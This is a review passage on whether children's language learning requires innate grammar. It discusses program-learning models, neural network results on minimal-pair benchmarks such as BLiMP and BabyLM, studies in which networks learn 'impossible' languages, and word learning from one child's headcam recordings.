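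Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al.*, answered that the trigram model had been tried only on finite-state languages, which it can represent. On languages beyond that class, it failed by the same measure. (They slightly overstate the case, since a trigram model cannot represent every finite-state language. Horning's strings with an even number of *a*'s are a counterexample.)

This means the measure can still be used to distinguish powerful learners from weak ones, but it doesn't provide evidence about rare sentences. After 200 strings from the English-like grammar, the learner's most probable programs agreed about many strings but disagreed about rarer ones. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare sentences, such as the questions that make up one in 2,000 of what a child hears. The English-like grammar contained no questions, so the program learner has not yet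 been tested on the sentences that started the dispute.

Murphy and Leivada (2022), in *A model for learning strings is not a model of language*, repeated the objection about meaning and noted that children hear false starts and errors, and sometimes several languages at once. Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, responded that their learner tolerates some noise and has to discover structure to generalise at all. They also argued that meaning would give a learner more evidence, so leaving it out made the task harder. That is true of learning which strings are allowed, but a child must also learn what the strings mean, and two programs can produce the same strings while grouping the words differently. Kodner and colleagues give the example of *They are flying airplanes*, which can describe pilots or the airplanes themselves.

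### What is innate in an unconstrained learner

Yang and Piantadosi defend their infinite hypothesis space by comparing it to the library in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which contains every possible book. The whole library takes only a few words to describe ("all possible books"), but most of its books take far more. Similarly, "all programs built from these operations" is shorter than a description of a carefully restricted set of grammars. They add that children need a general ability to learn procedures anyway, for arithmetic, cooking and games.

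In the 2017 preprint, Yuan Yang asks whether the infinitely many hypotheses are innate or only the capacity to generate them is. Yang leans towards the second view and compares this capacity to a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run but does not come with every program that people could write.

This is a sensible way to count what is built in, but it does not distinguish Yang and Piantadosi's position from Chomsky's. A child born with 22 yes-or-no parameters does not need to store 4.2 million grammars either, since the parameters generate them. The two sides disagree about whether the innate machinery is specific to language and whether it prevents children from considering some grammars.

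Yang and Piantadosi call their learner "maximally unconstrained", and in principle it can consider any language that a computer can produce. But it ranks some languages so low that it never learns them in practice. It had difficulty with the set of all strings that contain equal numbers of *a*, *b* and *c* in any order, because describing that set with the available operations takes a long program. Each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, so a program 30 bits longer than another starts out about a billion times less probable. The hypothesis space is therefore highly structured even though it excludes nothing.

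The ranking depends largely on the choice of operations. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (2025) highlights one operation in the published version that inserts one string into the middle of another. This operation shortens programs that link distant words, which is useful for human languages. The preprint's learner learned equal runs of *a* and *b* without it, but adding it moves such patterns up the ranking.

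With enough data the difference would stop mattering, because any set of operations that can express all computations can simulate any other with a program of fixed length. But a child's data are limited, and for rare constructions the ranking may determine what the child learns. Yang and Piantadosi chose operations that researchers already use to model how people learn other kinds of concepts, which is some reason to think the ranking is domain-general.

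## Neural networks that learn grammar and word meanings from data

A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes a little at a time so that the network predicts its data better. Its hypothesis space contains every possible setting of the weights. Unlike Yang and Piantadosi's learner, it starts without operations for building hypotheses or any rules or categories that a linguist would recognise.

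Current large language models have learned the grammar of many languages, although nobody built grammatical rules into them. Researchers disagree about how much text this learning requires, how much the design of the networks contributes, and whether any of it bears on how children learn language.

### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Researchers usually test a network's grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as *The boys walk* and *The boys walks*. The network passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. Researchers compare two sentences because a sentence's probability depends mostly on its words and meaning. *The vicars perambulate* is probably less likely than *The boys walks*, though only the first is grammatical. Within a pair, the words and meaning are nearly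 the same, so most of the difference in probability comes from grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* notes that some linguists object that researchers are holding networks to a lower standard than people, who can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) is a collection of 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages that test subject-verb agreement in number, person or gender. The "wrong" sentences had to be checked for each language, because some languages allow a mismatch. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb. The two best models tested, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both chose the grammatical sentence 90.2 percent of the time on average. They scored about 98 percent on the 10 percent of languages most common on the web, and about 80 percent on the 60 percent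 least common. Both models are well behind the best of 2026.

The much smaller Goldfish models did just as well. Each learned a single language from at most a gigabyte of text, which is roughly 170 million words for English. They averaged 93.8 percent on their 70 languages, compared with 92.6 percent for Llama and 93.2 percent for Gemma on the same languages. Agreement is one of the easier parts of grammar, though, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the test as fairly simple.

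### Training on a child's share of words

The largest models train on trillions of words. A child has heard about 50 million by age five, so a model trained on one trillion words gets 20,000 times as much. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the larger collection of text that year contained 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million of simplified Wikipedia, with the rest being adult conversation. Competitors may train on the text repeatedly, up to a total of a billion words. A child hears most sentences once, so even these networks get far more practice than a child does.

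The main test is BLiMP, which has 1,000 English minimal pairs for each of 67 types of contrast. Twenty people who took a sample of it agreed with the expected answer nearly 90 percent of the time individually, and 96 percent by majority vote. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports scores from the 2026 competition for its own networks and for GPT-2, an older standard design that the organisers use as a baseline. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, still has the highest scores in the 2026 review.

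| Model | BLiMP score after 10 million words | BLiMP score after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline, 2026 | 65% | 75% |
| Brasoveanu and colleagues, 2026 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 81% | 86% |

The comparison favors GPT-BERT, because competitors in 2024 could train on the text as many times as they liked. Its training text also included educational web pages and textbook-like writing that a larger language model had produced. Only about a tenth of the text was speech to children.

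Results in other languages look similar. The 2026 competition added tracks for Dutch and Chinese, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports best scores in May of 81.7 percent for Dutch, 78.6 percent for Chinese and 80.8 percent for English. Each language has its own test, so these scores cannot show which language is easiest to learn.

Ten times as much text adds only five to ten points, and it helps little with the constructions a network gets wrong after training on 10 million words. The kind of text also matters little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES transcripts scored the same on BLiMP as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

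These averages hide how models do on the cases that the argument for innate grammar depends on. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) introduced PoSH-Bench, a test of such cases. It includes the contrast between *Who do you wanna invite?*, which English speakers accept, and *Who do you wanna win?*, which most reject. GPT-2 scored 65 percent after training on 10 million words. On questions like *Is the boy who is smiling happy?* it scored barely above chance, and training on 50 million words did not help.

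Aditya Yedetore and colleagues had found much the same in 2023 with networks trained on 9.6 million words of CHILDES. The networks did not follow the rule that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Nur Lan and colleagues then tested the same networks on rarer constructions, such as *Which letter did you file without reading?*, and the networks again did little better than chance.

Perfors and colleagues' learner did better with the speech that Adam heard, but it was given word categories and complete grammars, while a network has to learn the categories and the structure together. Networks also learn from every repetition of a sentence. Counting repetitions led Perfors and colleagues' learner to favor grammars without nested phrases, so repetition may be part of the reason networks do worse.

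### What a transformer brings to the task

Nearly all of these networks are transformers, a design from 2017 that relies on a mechanism called attention. Suppose a network has read *The keys to the cabinet* and has to predict the next word. It computes a score *s* for each earlier word, which measures how relevant that word is at this point, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of word *j* = e^(*s*ⱼ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + …)

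It then adds up the information from the earlier words in proportion to their shares. If *keys* scores 2 and *cabinet* scores 0, and we ignore the other words, *keys* gets 88 percent and *cabinet* 12 percent. The network therefore mostly uses the information that the subject is plural, and *are* becomes more probable than *is*. Training sets the weights that produce the scores, so nobody has to program the network to look for subjects.

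Attention gives the hypothesis space structure, though it is not a rule of grammar. The network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns from the third word of one sentence also applies to the thirtieth word of another. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so evidence about *dog* is relevant to *wombat*. It can also connect distant words as directly as neighbouring ones.

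The training method matters as well. GPT-2 learns by predicting each word from the words before it, while BERT-type networks learn by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. ELC-BERT, a network of this type, scored 80 percent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, more than GPT-2 scored after 100 million. This advantage may have little bearing on how children learn, because they hear speech in order and must also produce it.

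Brasoveanu and colleagues changed the attention mechanism. Ordinary attention retrieves information about the earlier word, but a quarter of their network's attention units instead retrieve information about the relation between two words, along with an abstract tag for the earlier word's position. They were inspired by an experiment in which seven-month-olds learned a pattern such as ABA from a few syllables and recognised it in new ones. Trained on 10 million words, their best network scored 70.7 percent in a controlled comparison and the best ordinary transformer 68.2 percent, with the largest gains in agreement and in limits on question formation. Giving relations more than half of the units lowered the score. The two networks also differed in other details, so the change to attention may not account for the whole gain.

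A small network can outperform a much larger one. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a network with 12 million weights that scored 71.2 percent after training on 10 million words, six points above the baseline GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

Networks also seem to be biased towards simple patterns. Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that language models favour simple sequences even when their weights are random. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning syntax without planting trees*, trained transformers on small artificial languages and found that those trained to predict the next word learned rules about phrases. They tended to do so when a nested grammar was also the shortest description of the data. Perfors and colleagues' learner chose a nested grammar under the same condition. If this holds for real speech, the networks that failed on CHILDES may have seen too little variety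 for a nested grammar to be the shortest description.

The random starting weights may contribute too. As *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) explains, researchers think a larger network is more likely to contain, by luck, a part that already suits the task. These preferences matter most when data are scarce. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes the general point that with as much input as a child gets, the design and starting weights mostly determine what a model becomes. A BabyLM's score therefore reflects its inductive bias at least as much as the information in the text.

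### Languages that nobody speaks

Researchers can also train networks on languages that no human community uses, to find out which patterns a network's design makes easier to learn. In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The New York Times* that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Chomsky reasons that if a network learns every pattern equally well, its success with English does not help explain why human languages are as they are.

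Very little evidence existed at the time. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers had found in 2020 that older networks could learn subject-verb agreement even in partly reversed sentences. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on a larger scale by systematically altering the BabyLM text and training GPT-2 on each version five times.

They measured how well each network had learned its language by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. A network that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. GPT-2 reads pieces of words rather than whole words, so most of the alterations applied to pieces.

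| Altered language | What Kallini and colleagues changed | Perplexity compared with the English-like control |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Highest |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | Next highest |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within every run of 3, 5 or 10 pieces | Lower, and lowest for runs of 3 |
| Reversal | The whole sentence, or its last part, runs backwards | Fairly close to the control |
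| Counting rule | The verb's ending appears four words, or four pieces, after the verb | Almost equal to the control |

Networks learned English, or something very close to it, most easily in every comparison, which counts against the claim that they learn everything equally well. But the size of each gap means different things for different languages.

No learner could do well on the random shuffle. A sentence of ten different words has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling adds up to log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits of unpredictability, or about 2.2 bits per word, which can make even a perfect learner's perplexity 4.5 times as high. The commentary *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this kind of objection, which is associated with Bowers. It argues that the altered languages that are hard for networks to learn are more complex or more random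 than English, so the difficulty does not show a human-like bias.

Reversing a sentence adds no randomness. The probability of the whole sentence is the same whichever end one starts from, so a perfect learner would do equally well in both directions. GPT-2 did almost equally well in both, though no human language is a mirror image of English.

The counting rules barely changed overall perplexity, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the verb endings alone. In their languages, *He cleans his very messy bookshelf* becomes *He clean his very messy bookshelf* plus a marker for the singular, which comes right after the verb, four words later, or four word pieces later. GPT-2 predicted the marker best when it came right after the verb. It did better counting pieces than counting words, since pieces are the units it reads.

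Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, argues that this comparison does not test linguists' claim that counting rules are harder than rules about phrases when both link words at a distance. Kallini and colleagues instead compared a counting rule that puts a marker four words away with a rule that puts it zero words away, so distance alone could explain the result. Both languages also contain the same English questions and the same agreement with the subject, so neither has more rules about phrases than the other.

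Hunter suggests fairer tests, one of which compares two languages. In the first, the marker always comes after the verb's object, as in *He clean it* + marker + *with a big red broom*. In the second, it comes four words after the verb, as in *He clean it with a big* + marker + *red broom*. If networks resembled people, they should learn the first language much more easily, although the marker is often some distance from the verb in both. The test requires deciding what counts as an object, which linguists dispute for phrases like *look up the number*.

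This objection seems right, and it leaves Kallini and colleagues with a narrower finding. They suggest that GPT-2 is biased towards information locality, meaning that words that help predict each other are close together. People may share this bias, because they too process language as it arrives, but the bias is different from a preference for phrases.

Follow-up work has made the separation between possible and impossible languages look less clean. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the method to 12 languages from four families. GPT-2 could largely tell real languages from altered ones, but some altered languages were easier for it to learn than some real ones. The study also tested different orders of words like *this*, numerals, adjectives and nouns. Perplexity did not separate the orders that occur in the world's languages from those that never do, but a test of how well the networks generalized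 each pattern did separate them. The paper concludes that the networks' biases are weaker than those of human learners.

Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested more languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart about equally easily. The findings of these two studies differ less than their titles suggest, since both found overlap. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that Kallini and colleagues had no linguistic basis for ranking one impossible language as more impossible than another.

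*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports larger gaps. GPT-2's final loss, its average error in predicting each piece of text, was 0.83 for English, 1.63 for English with an unnatural negation rule based on odd and even numbers, and 1.81 for reversed English. The researchers trained only one network per language. The loss for English is also far lower than language models normally achieve on new text, so the network had probably memorised part of its training data.

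Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, tested what networks can do in such languages after learning them. On minimal pairs from altered versions of English, the networks' scores fell only gradually as the alterations further separated words that predict each other. But when writing sentences, these networks produced far fewer good long ones than networks that had learned English. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that impossible languages may not exist in the world because speakers could not produce them well enough to pass them on. As Hunter describes it, the linguists' claim is stronger, that a child would never develop such a language in the first place, and the networks' gradual decline on minimal pairs does not support it.

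### Words and pictures from one child's camera

All of these networks learned from text alone, so they never had to work out which thing a word refers to. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, published by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues in 2024, describes a network that faced a similar problem. It learned from recordings made by a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about one percent of the child's waking time and included about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

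The network has one part that turns a frame into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and dissimilar otherwise. If people often say *ball* when a ball is in view, the list for *ball* becomes similar to the lists for frames that show balls. This is a form of cross-situational learning. The network is closer to a global learner than a local one, because every pairing changes its weights a little and it never settles on a single guess.

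The test gave the network a word and four pictures from the same child's videos. Across 22 words, it chose the right picture 61.6 percent of the time. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images, scored 66.7 percent. The network's 61.6 percent is what it would score if it could identify the right picture for about 49 percent of the items and guessed on the rest. On clean pictures of objects it had not seen before, it scored 34.7 percent, which corresponds to identifying about 13 percent.

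So a network can learn some names from a small part of one child's experience, without a built-in preference for whole objects or for one name per thing. But it learned only a modest amount, and it received separate words because people had transcribed the speech. We can conclude little about verbs, since the test words named visible categories such as *ball* and *car*, and still frames hide most actions.

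Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, checked whether the result depended on that one child. They used software to transcribe recordings from all three children in the collection, which gave about seven times as much data. Networks of several designs again learned to match words with things, though results varied from child to child.

Later work has concentrated on how poorly speech and video match. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) found that everyday recordings contain fairly few clear moments in which someone names a thing while the infant can see it. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, note that when each utterance is paired with a single frame, the named thing is often missing from the frame or hidden among other things. They therefore built in a preference for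 treating the scene as a set of objects that persist over time. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) replaced still frames with short video clips, which could help with words for actions.

Silva and colleagues' design resembles the preference for whole objects that Markman and Wachtel found in three-year-olds. The design builds in an assumption about the visual world, so it supports the idea that a useful bias need not be specific to language. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a competition for such models, but it is only now starting, so there are no shared scores like those for grammar yet.

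### Rules for new words, and words one at a time

If grammar is linked and word meanings are not, a network should apply grammatical rules even to words that were rare in its training data, but should learn each word's meaning from that word's own uses. The evidence mostly fits this prediction.

In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues trained BERT networks from scratch and tested subject-verb agreement on pairs that had never occurred together in the training text. The networks usually got these right, so they had not simply memorised pairs. But they did worse with rare verbs, and worse still when one form of a verb was much more common than the other, whereas a rule that depended only on grammatical number would work equally well however common the verb was.

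Networks can also infer a construction from related ones. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every phrase like *a beautiful five days* from a BabyLM collection. Networks trained on the remaining text still preferred these phrases to scrambled versions, apparently because they had seen similar ones such as *a few days*. Perfors and colleagues thought children could use this kind of indirect evidence.

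In a harder test, the BabyLM organisers asked whether networks prefer the same past tense as people for made-up verbs, choosing for example between *veeded*, *ved* and *vode*. Charpentier and colleagues report that scores did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise. They suggest that the networks first memorise forms or overextend patterns, and only later generalise properly. By Holehouse and Blythe's two estimates, a three-year-old has heard roughly 5 million or 24 million words, and many three-year-olds already say things like *feeled*. Networks therefore seem to need more exposure than children to reach this point.

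Words and facts are different, because learning one helps little with learning another. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) by counting how many training documents mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. Larger models since then have learned far more facts, but they are still weakest on rare ones, as the theorem about facts seen once would predict.

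Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on invented biographies to measure separately how much a network can store and how often it must see a fact. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, a network stored about two bits per weight, and with 100 exposures about one. At one bit per weight, fewer than a million weights would hold the 870,000 bits needed to pair 60,000 words with 60,000 meanings. A network therefore has ample room for a vocabulary, and the number of repetitions is the tighter limit. In these experiments a fact needed many repetitions, often in different wordings, before the network could use it reliably.

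Networks also learn words in a different order from children. The BabyLM organisers use how well a network predicts a word at different stages of training to estimate when it learned the word, then compare this with the age at which children learn it. The correlation was negative for the 2026 baseline. Of Brasoveanu and colleagues' two best networks, one showed no reliable relation and the other a negative one. This makes sense if networks learn mainly from word frequency. *The* and *of* are among the easiest words to predict, but a one-year-old has little need for them. *Ball* is rarer in text, but it names something a child can easily see and hold.

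### Learning a new word from a few uses

Current large models can also learn an invented word from a single description and use it sensibly for the rest of the conversation. The model's weights don't change, so it loses the word when the conversation ends. This ability depends on parts of the network that find and continue earlier patterns in the text. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that these parts appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is more text than networks trained on a child's amount of input receive.

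Training a network directly for the skill can overcome the shortage. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method called Minnow, in which the researchers take several sentences that share a word and replace the word with a placeholder. The network reads some of the sentences and must produce another that uses the placeholder correctly. The researchers repeat this with many words, so the network cannot succeed by remembering any of them and has to learn to work out how an unknown word behaves.

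Networks trained this way from scratch, on a child-sized amount of child-directed speech, did about as well with new words as a large model trained on orders of magnitude more text. As in the nine-week shape study with toddlers, practice with some words produced a bias that helped with others. The method reduces how many uses of a new word the network needs, at least for learning how to use it in a sentence, but the network still needs at least one because words are arbitrary. The test does not check whether the network connects the word with anything in the world or remembers it later.

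### What the networks show about children

In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023), Piantadosi argued that language models undermine the case for innate grammar. They acquire grammar from data, with a general design and no principles specific to language. This is a good argument against the claim that no learner could get a grammar from examples without such principles. Theoretical work on ideal learners had already refuted that claim, and the models are a working counterexample.

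Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, however, was about what children can learn from what they hear, and large language models have read thousands of times as much. The 2026 review of BabyLM research therefore rejects the claim that these models have refuted the argument. Networks trained on a child-sized amount of input score below people, and they score lowest on the constructions in dispute.

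The review also makes clear that these failures do not prove that children need Universal Grammar. A BabyLM lacks many other things that children have, including a view of the scene, people whose intentions it could guess, and earlier experience of objects and events. Design changes unrelated to grammar have already raised scores more than training on ten times as much text does, so the present scores are not a limit on what such learners can do.

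Bowers objects to any use of the models as evidence about people. Infants learn quickly from little speech and, as far as anyone knows, learn only languages of the human type. Networks need far more data and can learn reversed sentences nearly as easily as normal ones. The objection about data is strong, but the one about impossible languages is harder to assess, because nobody can raise a child on reversed English, and teaching adults rules that no language has is only a rough substitute.

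Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the study by Kallini and colleagues, take a middle position. They see the models' soft preferences as useful evidence but do not think the models make linguistics unnecessary. Their view fits the results on word order better than Chomsky's flat statement does, because networks learn some patterns more easily than others. But it would be more convincing if the networks' preferences matched those of people on a test like Hunter's, where distance cannot explain the outcome.

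The review raises a further doubt about the networks as models of children. If they learned as children do, training them on speech to children instead of encyclopedia articles should change what they learn, but it makes little consistent difference. This may not be a strong objection, because Tsimane' children hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn their language. Children may depend on such speech less than evidence from English-speaking families suggests.

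Some of the disagreement is about what it means to know a grammar. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* points out that arguments for innate grammar usually rely on people's judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable, whereas researchers usually test networks by comparing probabilities. A network only has to give *What do you wonder whether Jack bought?* a lower probability than a similar grammatical sentence, which it can learn to do from positive evidence alone, without ever ruling the question out. People who think that speakers' judgments are themselves reactions to low probability will regard much of the problem as solved, provided that a network can learn this from as many words as a child hears, but those who think that English speakers have a rule against the question, and not just a low expectation of hearing it, will still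 want an explanation of how children learn the rule.
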